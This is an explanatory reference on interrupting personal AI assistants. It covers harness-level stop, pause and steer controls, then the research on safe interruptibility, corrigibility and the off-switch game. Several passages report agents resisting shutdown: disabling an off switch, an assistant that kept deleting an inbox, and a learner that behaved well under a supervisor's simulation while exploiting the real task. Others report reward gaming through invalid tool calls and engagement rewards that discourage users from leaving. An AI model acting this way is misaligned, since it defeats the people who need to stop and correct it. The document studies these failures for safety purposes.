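# Interrupting a personal AI assistant: stopping it, slowing it down and pausing it without losing data or standing

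## What it takes to interrupt a personal AI assistant

A personal AI assistant is a system that answers questions and carries out tasks for one user. It is built around a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. Other software connects the model to the user's mail, calendar, files and devices, so that the assistant can also do things like sort an inbox or pay for a train ticket. Engineers call such systems agents. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and use of tools. The model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs an answer from a person.

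OpenClaw, a well-known example, is an open-source assistant released in November 2025. People run it on their own machines and write to it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or Slack. Singapore's regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes OpenClaw's growth as explosive in its *Case Study* (2026) on using the assistant responsibly.

A user can interrupt a chatbot just by closing the window, but an assistant that runs on a schedule and has access to a bank card keeps working after the window closes. To interrupt it, the user has to reach whichever part is doing the work, and that part differs from case to case.

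### The parts of an assistant

A personal AI assistant might have two duties. Every half hour, it goes through new mail, files the newsletters and drafts replies to the rest. It also books travel on request, and this morning its user asked for a train to Lyon and two nights in a hotel. Both duties depend on the same seven parts.

- The model reads text and returns text, which may include a request to use a tool. On its own it cannot send a message or charge a card.
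- The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It passes messages in, carries out the tool requests that come back, and can halt the cycle. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, defines it as the layer that turns model output into outside action and keeps track of state between one call to the model and the next.
- Tools are the functions that the harness can run, such as searching the mailbox, moving a message or reserving a room.
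- The message queue holds whatever the user sends while the assistant is busy.
- The scheduler starts work at set times. An inbox check every 30 minutes is one of the stock uses in OpenClaw's *Automation*, a guide that also covers work triggered by new mail or by a call from an outside web service.
- The memory store keeps preferences and notes from one day to the next.
- Accounts and permissions are the mailbox, calendar and card that the assistant acts through, the tokens (stored credentials that stand in for a password), and the rules about what needs approval. Anthropic lets users set each action to always allow, ask first or block. OpenClaw, as IMDA warns, by default inherits every privilege of the computer account that installed it.

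A run is one continuous stretch of work, from a trigger to a final answer or a stop. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* divides it into intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence. In the example, the scheduler triggers the mail run at nine o'clock. The harness combines its standing instructions, some stored notes and the list of new messages into a text and sends it to the model. The model replies with a request to move a message. The harness checks the permission, moves the message, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. When the model returns a final answer, the harness delivers it and saves the record.

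This cycle helps explain why stopping can fail. The model receives nothing between calls, so if the user writes "stop" while the harness is moving forty messages, the model can't see it until the next call. Even then, the model may acknowledge the stop and still request another move, a failure Liu describes. The harness can stop the work more reliably because every move passes through it. Once it refuses to carry out tool requests, the model's next request has no effect.

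A dependable stop therefore has to be something the harness recognises by itself. OpenClaw has a list of about twenty English phrases, including "stop", "please stop" and "halt", that abort the running task when the user sends one as a message on its own. "Stop, not that folder" is not on the list, so under the documented rule it would be treated as an ordinary message, although a person in a hurry is at least as likely to write it as one of the listed phrases.

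The same difference applies to standing rules. A user can write "ask me before paying" into the assistant's instructions or set the payment tool to require approval. IMDA recommends enforcing the rule in the tool wherever the harm would be serious or irreversible, because the model may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its instructions.

### Six kinds of interruption

People say "stop" for several different things. Six terms keep them apart.

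- To stop is to end a run at once, with no promise that it can continue.
- To pause is to halt the assistant so that it can later continue from where it was.
- To steer is to give a new instruction to a run that is still going, without ending it.
- To reduce the cadence is to make the assistant wake, act or contact the user less often.
- To switch off is to end all its activity, however triggered, until the user turns it on again. The account and the data stay.
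- To leave for good is to take one's data out, have the remaining copies deleted, withdraw the assistant's access to one's accounts and end any payments.

Each of them has to reach different parts of the assistant in the example.

| What the user wants | Kind | What the interruption must reach |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't book that hotel" | Stop | The harness, any tool call already running, and messages waiting in the queue |
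| "Hold the trip until I've asked my sister" | Pause | The harness and a saved record of the half-made booking |
| "Somewhere cheaper, near the station" | Steer | The queue, and through it the model's next input |
| "Sort my mail twice a day" | Reduced cadence | The scheduler |
| "Nothing at all in August" | Switching off | The scheduler, every other trigger, and processes still running in the background |
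| "I'm moving to another service" | Leaving for good | The accounts and their tokens, the memory store, copies held by other companies, and the subscription |

Steering can come too late, though it looks the gentlest of these. In OpenClaw's *Command queue*, steering is the default for a message that arrives during a run. The harness delivers the message after the current tool calls finish and before it next calls the model. It does not abort a running tool, so a message like "somewhere cheaper" cannot hold back a payment in progress. A user who wants the newest message to end the current run must choose the interrupt setting instead.

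When a user stops a session, OpenClaw cancels the waiting messages before it aborts the active run. If the harness ended the run first, the queue could start the next message in a conversation that the user believed was over. The stop covers only one session, meaning one conversation or one job's own thread. A mail job running in its own session continues, which is a problem only if the user meant to stop everything and not just the hotel task.

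To switch off an assistant, the user or the maker must know every way its work can start. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* describes a command that disables one scheduled job without deleting it, and a setting that turns off the whole scheduler. But even with the scheduler off, a background process that finishes can trigger a follow-up run, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, which explains how the program's old periodic check became an ordinary job. Unwanted behaviour can also return through the assistant's memory. IMDA points out that an attacker can hide an instruction in an email, and that the assistant may store it, in which case it survives restarts. Stopping the assistant ends the current run but leaves the stored instruction in place for the next one.

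To leave for good, the user has to act outside the assistant. Deleting the app does not cancel a token that the mail provider has issued; the user has to revoke it with the provider. Copies of the user's data may also exist elsewhere. OpenClaw usually relies on an outside company's model and, IMDA notes, may send that company the user's messages, files and emails as context without the user knowing.

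### A pause without data

Someone who goes away for August may want a data-free pause, in which the assistant stops working and collects no data. It reads no mail, makes no recordings and adds nothing to its memory. When the pause ends, everything the user had stored is still there, including notes, history, unfinished drafts and scheduled jobs.

Crude methods either stop the assistant from collecting data or preserve the data it has stored, but not both. Deleting the account ends the collection but also erases the stored data. Muting notifications keeps that data, but the assistant continues to read the user's mail.

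Resuming after a pause also needs care. If the user pauses OpenClaw by shutting the program down, its scheduler will by default catch up on the recurring jobs it missed, though a setting tells it to skip them. Either way, the first mail run in September may well go through the mail that arrived in August. This technically respects the pause, since the assistant collected nothing during it, and it will satisfy a user who only wanted quiet. But if the user wanted to keep that month's correspondence private, the pause only delays the assistant's access, and the user would need some way to mark August's mail as off limits.

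Resuming can also fail without the user noticing. When a user archives a conversation in OpenClaw, the program disables the scheduled jobs tied to it and does not re-enable them when the user restores the conversation. No data is lost, but the mail stays unsorted until the user notices and turns the job back on.

### Five tests

An offer of control can go wrong at any of these points. Five tests make the cases comparable.

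1. The interruption is received. It reaches a part that can act on it, in the words or by the button that an ordinary user would try.
2. It takes effect everywhere the user meant it to, including queued messages, background processes and helper agents to which the assistant has handed part of the work.
3. It preserves work and data. For a task cut off halfway, Liu proposes a practical check: after the break the assistant still knows which steps it has finished, does no damaging step twice, and waits for the user's fresh approval before it goes on. An assistant that pays for the Lyon hotel a second time after a restart fails it.
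4. It stops data collection.
5. It carries no penalty. The user keeps the same standing, which means the price, access, features, history and treatment that they had before.

If a control exists on paper or on screen but fails any one of these tests, the assistant is only nominally interruptible. The tests were written for this reference to compare cases and don't come from any law or technical standard, so a product that fails one may still comply with every rule that applies to it.

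The tests also apply differently to each control. A stop doesn't guarantee that the run can continue, so the third test requires only that finished work, stored data and a record of what happened survive. OpenClaw may not meet even this requirement, because by default it writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer empties at each restart. A user who halts the assistant by rebooting may therefore lose the record of what it did. When the user steers the assistant instead, the run continues, and the fourth test matters only if the new instruction was to leave some of the data alone.

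### The Singapore Consensus

The closest thing to an agreed international definition of interruptibility is in a 2026 companion report to the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The report lists interruptibility as the eighth of ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. It means that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. The Consensus came out of a conference in Singapore in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government institutes, academics and civil society groups.

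Under the principle, developers should build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system. They should also make it possible to redirect an agent without ending the whole task, and provide degrees of intervention, from slowing and pausing to isolation and full termination. Deployers, the organisations that put an agent into service, should decide which events call for which degree. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in is responsible for halting it and, where necessary, undoing its effects.

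This definition is stricter than the five tests in requiring reversal, which would mean cancelling the Lyon hotel and recovering the money. The tests require only that the assistant leave things in order. The definition is less strict in other respects, because it doesn't cover whether data collection ends with the activity or what the person loses by interrupting it. The companion report leaves the safe retirement of agents, including exporting or deleting data and revoking credentials, to future work.

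These gaps exist because the principle is written for operators, who typically have administrative access and a technical staff. The individual user of a commercial assistant has a chat window and a settings page, both designed by the company that runs the service. That company may lose revenue when the user slows down or leaves, a conflict of interest that hardly arises when an operator interrupts its own system. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home is user, operator and deployer at once, so they have all the controls but must find out for themselves which ones work.

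### Whether the stop works, and whether the agent has reason to avoid it

Discussions of AI shutdown often confuse two questions. The first is whether a stop command arrives and halts everything it should. The second is whether the agent has a reason to avoid being stopped, as it might if its training rewards finished tasks and a stop prevents it from finishing. Orseau and Armstrong's safe interruptibility, the property that being interrupted does not teach a learning agent to avoid or seek interruption, addresses the second question, so it does not help when a stop command is stuck in a queue.

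A stop command that never reaches the harness and an assistant that puts its goal above the operator's wishes can look identical to the user. Liu attributes the case of the OpenClaw assistant that kept deleting a researcher's inbox in February 2026 to the second failure, but the first would have looked the same on the screen. The two need different remedies. Pressing the stop button in the middle of a task and checking what keeps running tests the mechanism. It reveals little about motive, because an assistant with nothing to gain from continuing will pass easily and may behave differently on a task where it has something to lose by stopping.

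IMDA recommends placing kill switches, logging and limits on outgoing connections in a separate layer that the agent can neither access nor modify. OpenClaw does something similar with its scheduler. An administrator can ask the assistant to change or remove scheduled jobs, but the harness grants permission for one operation at a time, ties it to that run and lets it expire after 60 seconds. This separation makes the agent's motives less important, but they still matter because an assistant that can start background processes could leave work running after it is stopped, and one that writes persuasively could talk its user out of stopping it.

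## The 2016 theory of safely interruptible agents

An agent that learns from experience can learn to avoid its own stop button, even if nobody meant to teach it that. In the 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute explained how this happens and proved that some learning methods don't have this problem.

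"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that can either stay inside and sort boxes or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so the designers give 1 point for it and 0.6 for sorting. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is caught in the rain, a person has to shut it down quickly and carry it inside. The robot gets no points for that trip.

The points are the reward, a number that a reinforcement learning agent receives after each step and learns to maximise over time. Leaving aside the step of walking out, which earns nothing, a trip is worth 1 point in the job as designed, but only 0.5 on average once the shutdowns are included. Sorting earns 0.6, so the robot learns to stay inside. The shutdowns were meant to protect it from the rain and had nothing to do with how useful carrying boxes is, but the learning process still lowers its estimate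 of what carrying boxes is worth.

Deleting interrupted episodes from the training data doesn't remove the bias that interruptions cause. *Safely Interruptible Agents* cites a short worked example, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, in which an agent chooses between two options, the first truly worth 1/3 and the second 1/2 (both counted from the next step). The first option sometimes leads to a state where the operator always interrupts. Once those episodes are deleted, only the lucky outcomes of the first option remain in the data, and its estimated worth rises to 2/3. The agent switches to it and is interrupted more often than before. Armstrong had also proposed giving the agent a compensating reward, which the next section covers.

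### Overriding the agent's choice

Orseau and Armstrong change the agent's behaviour and leave its rewards and observations as they are. The agent's policy, written π, assigns a probability to each action a, given the history h of everything the agent has seen and done. An interruption temporarily replaces this policy with another. The interruption scheme has three parts.

- The initiation function I(h) lies between 0 and 1 and gives the degree to which the history calls for an interruption. It might be 1 when the operator's signal has arrived or when the robot stands at the edge of a cliff.
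- The bound θₜ, also between 0 and 1, limits how likely the agent is to obey such a call at step t.
- The interruption policy πINT is what the agent does while interrupted, such as stopping all motion or going back inside.

Together they turn any policy π into an interruptible policy, INTθ(π):

INTθ(π)(a | h) = θₜ · I(h) · πINT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ · I(h)) · π(a | h)

When the operator has pressed the button, I(h) = 1. If θₜ is 0.9, the robot then follows the interruption policy with probability 0.9 and its own policy with probability 0.1. I and θ describe how the agent responds once someone has pressed the button, not how often people press it, so they are part of the agent.

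This placement changes what the robot learns. If the shutdown is an event in the robot's world, the robot learns that half its trips outside are wasted, as it would learn any other fact about the outdoors. Under the scheme, the robot's motors carry out "go back in" when its own policy would have picked "carry the box", and the learning algorithm treats the turn as the robot's own decision. The data then correctly show that turning round gives no reward and that carrying a box gives a reward of 1. By the paper's own account, this solves half of the problem. The algorithm must also avoid assigning a lower value to places because actions were forced there.

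An agent that obeyed every call from the start might never try other actions in the situations where calls occur, and so never learn their value there. θ, the probability that the agent obeys a call, therefore has to start below 1. It must also rise towards 1, because people want the button to work reliably. One schedule that meets the conditions of the proofs is θ = 1 − c′/√n, where n counts the visits to the current state and c′ is a constant above 0 and no greater than 1. With c′ = 1, the agent ignores one call in ten at the hundredth visit and one in a hundred at the ten-thousandth. A smaller c′ makes ignored calls rarer from the start but never rules them out. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

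### What the definition requires

The value of a policy is the total expected reward from following it from now on, with later rewards counting for less. Under a discount γ between 0 and 1, a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

To judge whether an agent is safely interruptible, imagine that it has learned for a long time under interruptions, and that they now cease for good. If it has learned the task properly, it should do about as well from here as the best possible policy would. In symbols, with π* as the best policy and hₜ as the history that the interrupted agent has lived through up to step t:

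V(π*, hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, where INTθ(π) produced hₜ and θₜ → 1

The gap must shrink to zero with probability one, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, given some suitable schedule for θ. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero. In both versions the agent ends up acting as if no interruption will come again, so the definition excludes both avoiding and seeking interruptions.

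An agent that maximises the reward it actually gets, including when it is interrupted, can fail to meet this definition. Theorem 8 proves this with an example that has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, the agent can take action b, which gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps it there, or action a, which gives a reward of 1 and moves it to state 2. In state 2, action a again gives a reward of 1, but an interruption there can force the agent to take b, which gives no reward.

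| Behaviour | Value without interruptions | Value when θ is at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose a | 2 | At most 1.75 |
| Always choose b in state 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The 1.75 is the sum of 1 for the first step, at most 0.25 for the second (the reward counts half, and the interruption removes it half the time) and at most 0.5 for everything after. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore correctly chooses the policy worth 1.8. It never enters state 2, so the operator never gets to interrupt it. At every step it earns 0.9, while the best uninterrupted policy would earn 1, so the gap in value between them stays at 0.2.

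### Q-learning and Sarsa

Two standard learning methods fall on opposite sides of this line. Both keep a table Q that estimates, for each state s and action a, the value of taking that action there and behaving well afterwards. After each step, the agent receives a reward r, reaches a new state s′, and moves the old entry a little towards a new target, by an amount that depends on the learning rate α.

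Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)], where the maximum runs over all actions a′

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · Q(s′, a′)], where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

In the two-state world, suppose the table already holds the correct values, so that in state 2 action a is worth 2 and action b is worth 1. The agent takes a in state 1, receives 1 and arrives in state 2, where an interruption forces it to take b. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in state 2, whatever the agent did there, so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and its estimate doesn't change. Sarsa uses the value of the forced action, so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If interruptions occur half the time, Sarsa's targets average 1.75, which is below the 1.8 that b offers in state 1, so the agent starts to avoid state 2.

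Q-learning is off-policy, so it learns the value of the best behaviour while following another. Sarsa is on-policy and learns the value of the behaviour it follows, including forced actions. Interruptions still affect Q-learning by changing which entries it updates and how often. But all entries converge to their correct values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely, and Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa is not, so they changed one term to produce Safe Sarsa. It samples the next action, a′, afresh from the agent's own policy, which gives the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption. The proof is then the same as for Q-learning.

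*Safely Interruptible Agents* also proved the weaker property for an idealised agent that no computer could run. This agent goes through a list of all computable deterministic worlds, acts optimally for the first one that fits its history, and occasionally explores at random. The result was a reply to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, objected that the method only changes what happens after an actual interruption. An agent that foresees a shutdown and understands that it must keep running to reach its goal could resist before it is ever interrupted. It would also have no reason to preserve the code that makes it indifferent to interruption.

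The proof and the objection are compatible. The idealised agent plans as if it will carry out all its own choices, and it cannot change how it plans. So an agent can be highly capable without resisting shutdown, but the theorem does not guarantee this for other designs.

### The off-switch gridworld

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented the first well-known test with neural networks. It used eight kinds of small puzzle on boards of at most ten by ten cells. In the off-switch puzzle, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. The direct route passes through a corridor cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent until the episode ends. The agent can also take a detour and step on a button that disables the interruption.

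A2C, an on-policy method, learned to make the detour and press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, ignored the button, as the theory predicts. To get this result, the researchers had to change Rainbow's code slightly so that, when the interruption overrode a move, Rainbow learned from the move that took place and not the one it had proposed. The guarantee therefore depends on which action the training record contains.

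Another puzzle from the set shows a drawback of indifference. A flask of whisky on the way to a gold coin gives 5 extra points but makes 90 percent of the agent's later moves random. Rainbow drinks the whisky because it values each state as if it will act perfectly from then on. With a Sarsa update, it learned to walk round the flask. Disregarding forced actions protects the off switch, but it also makes the agent overlook damage it does to itself.

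Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, repeated both tests with simpler learners and found that whether a learner is on-policy or off-policy does not determine the outcome. Their "virtual" Sarsa is on-policy but does not tamper with the off switch. Like Safe Sarsa, it samples the next action, a′, from the agent's own policy.

| Learning method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
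|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Whether a method learns to avoid interruptions depends on the quantity it optimises in the long run. An evolution strategy tries out whole policies and keeps those that collect the most reward, so it favours policies that avoid anything that reduces the reward, including interruptions.

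Langlois and Everitt also built a test with a flawed reward that the agent could exploit. A supervisor first simulated the agent's policy and aborted the real task if the simulation showed the exploit. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both the simulation and the real task, and the supervisor repeatedly caught it. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Q-learning earned far less reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable because it makes the flaw easy to see.

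### Several learners at once

A method that is safe for one agent may fail when others learn beside it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam sits in the front car and often takes over to brake, which slows both cars down, but he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, despite a small penalty for doing so. Adam becomes too afraid to brake when there is snow on the road, even though his brake still works.

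With several learners there may be no single best policy to converge to, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced the definition. They require that every agent never stop exploring and that, given the current state, action and estimates, the next update not depend on how likely interruptions are. Q-learning agents meet this definition if they observe everyone's actions, but not if they see only their own. For example, suppose two agents score a point whenever they choose the same number, 0 or 1, and interruptions force the second agent to choose 1. The first then learns that 0 is nearly worthless, although it would be a good choice without interruptions.

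Their remedy is a signal that tells each agent when any agent has been interrupted, so that it can drop those steps from its learning. In the earlier example, deleting interrupted episodes introduced a bias because the episodes were deleted according to where they had led. Dropping interrupted steps avoids that bias in their model because the chance of an interruption depends on the state and the action but not on how the action turned out. The remaining steps therefore keep good and bad outcomes in their true proportions.

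### What carries over to present assistants

The theory deals with the agent's motives and assumes that a mechanism for interrupting it exists. El Mhamdi and colleagues write that installing a kill switch is "no technical challenge", which is not true of the assistants in the previous section. The theory assumes that the first two of the five tests are met and does not address the other three. Its definition has no term for the user's data, a hotel booking cut off halfway, or the price and features the user has afterwards.

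Its other assumptions also fit an assistant badly. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has written a correct reward, but nobody knows how to write one for "sort my mail sensibly." The results for Q-learning and Sarsa require an agent that can get from any state to any other and that tries every action infinitely often. An assistant can't bring back a permanently deleted message, and no user would want it to explore by deleting messages. Under the schedule for θ, the stop button would also sometimes fail by design, more often at the beginning, when a new user is most likely to need it.

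The learning methods also differ. Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of filling in a table of values. Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether methods that search for a policy directly could easily be made safe. Leike and colleagues class policy-gradient methods as unsafe but sometimes repairable. When Langlois and Everitt ran REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, it behaved unlike every other algorithm they had analysed, and they left a precise account to later work. So the 2016 theorems don't guarantee safe interruptibility for the models inside current assistants.

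The underlying problem depends on whether a user's interruptions reach the training data. A model with fixed weights can't learn from one interruption to avoid the next, except through notes in its memory. But some companies now train on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, the maker of a code editor, turns users' reactions to its coding agent into rewards and can release an updated model as often as every five hours. The training data are almost entirely on-policy, meaning that they are generated by the same version of the model that is being trained.

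Cursor's team had a problem similar to the deletion bias. At first they discarded every example in which the model had made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could not bring a negative reward. The team then counted invalid calls as failures. Stopped runs pose the same dilemma, although this is an inference and Jackson and colleagues do not discuss stopped runs. If a developer discards the runs that users stop, the model may learn to provoke a stop when a task is going badly. If the developer counts them as failures, the model may learn to avoid stops, for instance by finishing the risky step before the user can react.

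How an interruption is recorded may matter here too, as it did in the gridworld. When a harness blocks a request to delete a message, the training record keeps the interruption separate from the task only if it notes that the harness stepped in, instead of pairing the blocked request with the poor result.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) restricts its controls to agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. It excludes agents that work exactly as engineered but pursue the wrong goal, such as the warehouse robot.

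Orseau and Armstrong recognised that planned pauses raise a difficulty. If the operator switches a robot off at two every night, or announces a stop in advance, the robot should not resist, but it should also put its work in order first. They thought this might need "a completely different solution". A learner that acts as if no interruption will come has no reason to save its work before one, so it would not suit someone who wants to suspend an assistant for August and find the half-made travel plans intact.

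### When a departure counts as lost reward

The warehouse robot stays inside because it loses reward each time it is shut down. If a company tunes a product to increase the time users spend on it, the product can come to discourage them from leaving for the same reason. This comparison is an inference that Orseau and Armstrong do not make, but some companies have published the reward signals it is based on.

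The clearest case is Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a scoring model trained on users' behaviour. In its basic form, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it and as a failure if the user left instead. The chatbot drafted four replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. In a 30-day trial with new users, this lengthened conversations by 23.6 percent and raised the share of users still active on day 30 by 12.1 percent, relative to the same chatbot without scoring. A version that also marked down replies the user had asked to regenerate raised that share by 30.3 percent.

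Someone who puts the phone away because the train has arrived produces the same label as someone who is bored. Similarly, the robot's reward doesn't distinguish a shutdown for rain from one for poor work. But the warehouse's designers regard the shutdown as outside the task, whereas Chai made the user's continued presence the task.

The repairs from 2016 would therefore not help, because Q-learning and Safe Sarsa disregard an interruption only if it overrides the agent's action. A user's departure is an event in the agent's environment rather than an override, so every method in the table above would learn to prevent it if it could. Langlois and Everitt point out, for their own experiments, that the designer has to choose whether an intervention overrides the agent's action or is an event in its environment. A developer who wanted a chatbot to be indifferent to goodbyes would have to keep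 the user's departure from affecting the reward.

Rewards of this sort can also affect how a system treats a pause. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) describes a system trained to minimise the time between a user's last request in one session and the first request in the next. If a user took August off, such a system would be rewarded for anything that brought them back sooner. Pinterest now uses rewards for deeper sessions and for retention in several parts of its service, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026).

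These examples are recommenders and a chat app, and they don't show that any maker of an assistant with access to mail and calendars trains it this way. If one did, the assistant would probably send messages that try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye, which a later section covers.

Companies can also model departures differently. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) assumes that each user has a fixed chance of becoming inactive in any period, whatever the app does. Within that model, the system gains nothing by trying to keep users from leaving, which resembles the indifference to interruption that Orseau and Armstrong described. It can still earn reward by filling more of the user's day.

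## The off-switch game and other reasons for an agent to accept being stopped

Orseau and Armstrong's theorem does not resolve Yudkowsky's worry about an agent that foresees being stopped and resists in advance. Other researchers have tried to remove the agent's reasons for resisting, and the oldest proposal is to compensate it for whatever it loses by being stopped.

### Compensating the agent

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A capable AI would respond by taking control of the detonator or of the person. Armstrong wanted the AI to value both outcomes equally, so that it would gain nothing by interfering. Its utility function u gives every possible course of events a number for how well it serves the AI's goal. In the cases where the detonation happens, the designer replaces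 u with a corrected version, v:

v = u − (expected u if it happens) + (expected u if it does not)

On average, the AI now does equally well either way. Armstrong proved that the likelihood of the event doesn't affect the AI's decisions beforehand. The proof works best if something truly random, such as a quantum measurement, sets off the explosives.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to a shutdown button. It calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and creates only agents that are also corrigible. In the paper's model of shutdown, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again.

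A fixed reward for shutting down does not work. Suppose that finishing the Lyon booking is worth 10 to the assistant. If shutting down is worth 2, the assistant has a reason to keep its user from the button. If it is worth 50, the assistant has a reason to provoke a stop, for instance by misbehaving. Only a reward of 10 balances the two, and the right figure changes whenever the prospects of the task change. Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction that moves with those prospects:

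f(a) = E[Uₙ | no press, a] − E[Uₛ | press, a]

Here a is the agent's first action, Uₙ its utility from the normal task, Uₛ its utility for shutting down properly, and E the expected value. The agent receives Uₙ if nobody presses the button and Uₛ + f(a) if somebody does. It then shuts down on command, and it will not give up even a little utility to make the press more or less likely.

Soares and colleagues also found serious faults in this construction. Until someone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly as if nobody ever will, so it makes no effort to ensure that a shutdown would work. If it writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site, it will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines halt on command. An assistant built this way would hand work to helper agents that have no stop mechanism if that saved it a moment, and would fail the second of the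 five tests.

The correction can also give the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. But it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10, and the correction gives the agent the same 10 after tails. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this fault. They were less hopeful about fixing the neglect of helper agents, because that neglect follows from the balancing itself.

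### The off-switch game

An indifferent agent has no reason to resist or welcome being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about what its user wants can give an agent a reason to welcome it. In the game, the agent tries to get the best result for the user but does not know how much the user would value a particular action. It can act at once without consulting the user, switch itself off, or defer, which means telling the user what it intends and waiting for the user to allow the action or switch the agent off.

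Let U be the value of the action to the user, with switching off worth 0. Acting is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the agent considers possible. A user who judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring to the user is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is never less than E[U] or 0, so deferring is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better than both if the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

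Suppose an assistant has drafted a message. The assistant estimates that the message has a 0.8 chance of being worth +10 to the user and a 0.2 chance of doing harm worth −20.

| Choice | If the message is good | If it is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send it | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a user who is always right | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Ask a user who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −20e | 8 − 12e |

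With a perfect user, asking gains 4 points over sending because the user catches the harmful message. The gain depends entirely on how well the user's decision matches the quality of the message. If the user stopped messages at random, asking could never beat sending.

If the user errs with probability e, asking loses 8e from good messages blocked and 4e from harmful ones let through. Asking is still better than sending as long as 8 − 12e is more than 4, which means e is below one third. This limit is lower when the assistant is more confident. If it estimates a 0.95 chance that the message is good, sending is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so asking is better only if the user errs less than about one time in ten.

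Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the off-switch game is worth most to the user when the agent's uncertainty matches the evidence it has. An overconfident agent is hard to correct, but making the assistant as unsure as possible would leave it of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for an agent that estimates its user's preferences from what the user communicates. When the user sometimes errs, the agent will keep its off switch only if its estimate includes some uncertainty.

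### A user in a hurry

A user answering the assistant's questions on a station platform may well get more than a third of them wrong. In the off-switch game, an assistant that cares only about that user's interests would then send the message without asking. The assistant also estimates the error rate itself, so it may override a user who is more careful than it thinks.

In this example, a hurried user does more damage by pressing "stop" by reflex than by tapping "approve" without reading. Approving without reading earns 4 points on average, the same as if the assistant sent every message without asking. But if the user blocks more than half of the good messages, asking is worse than sending, even if the user catches every harmful one.

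The game also assumes that the time spent asking doesn't matter. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) point out that the main results depend on this assumption, as Freedman and Gleave showed earlier. If each question takes 1 point from the user, the tolerable error rate in the example falls from a third to a quarter. If each takes more than 4 points, the assistant should never ask.

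Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent should sometimes overrule a person. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But an adult in a hurry still has authority over their own mail, and may want a stop to work even when it is a mistake. The game's calculation includes only results and has no term for that authority. *Human Control* (2023) has a related limit. It gives conditions under which an agent that infers its user's wishes is always off when a vigilant user would want it off, but one condition is that the user never requests an unnecessary shutdown. The game's calculation is therefore better suited to deciding when an assistant should ask for approval than to deciding whether it should obey a stop.

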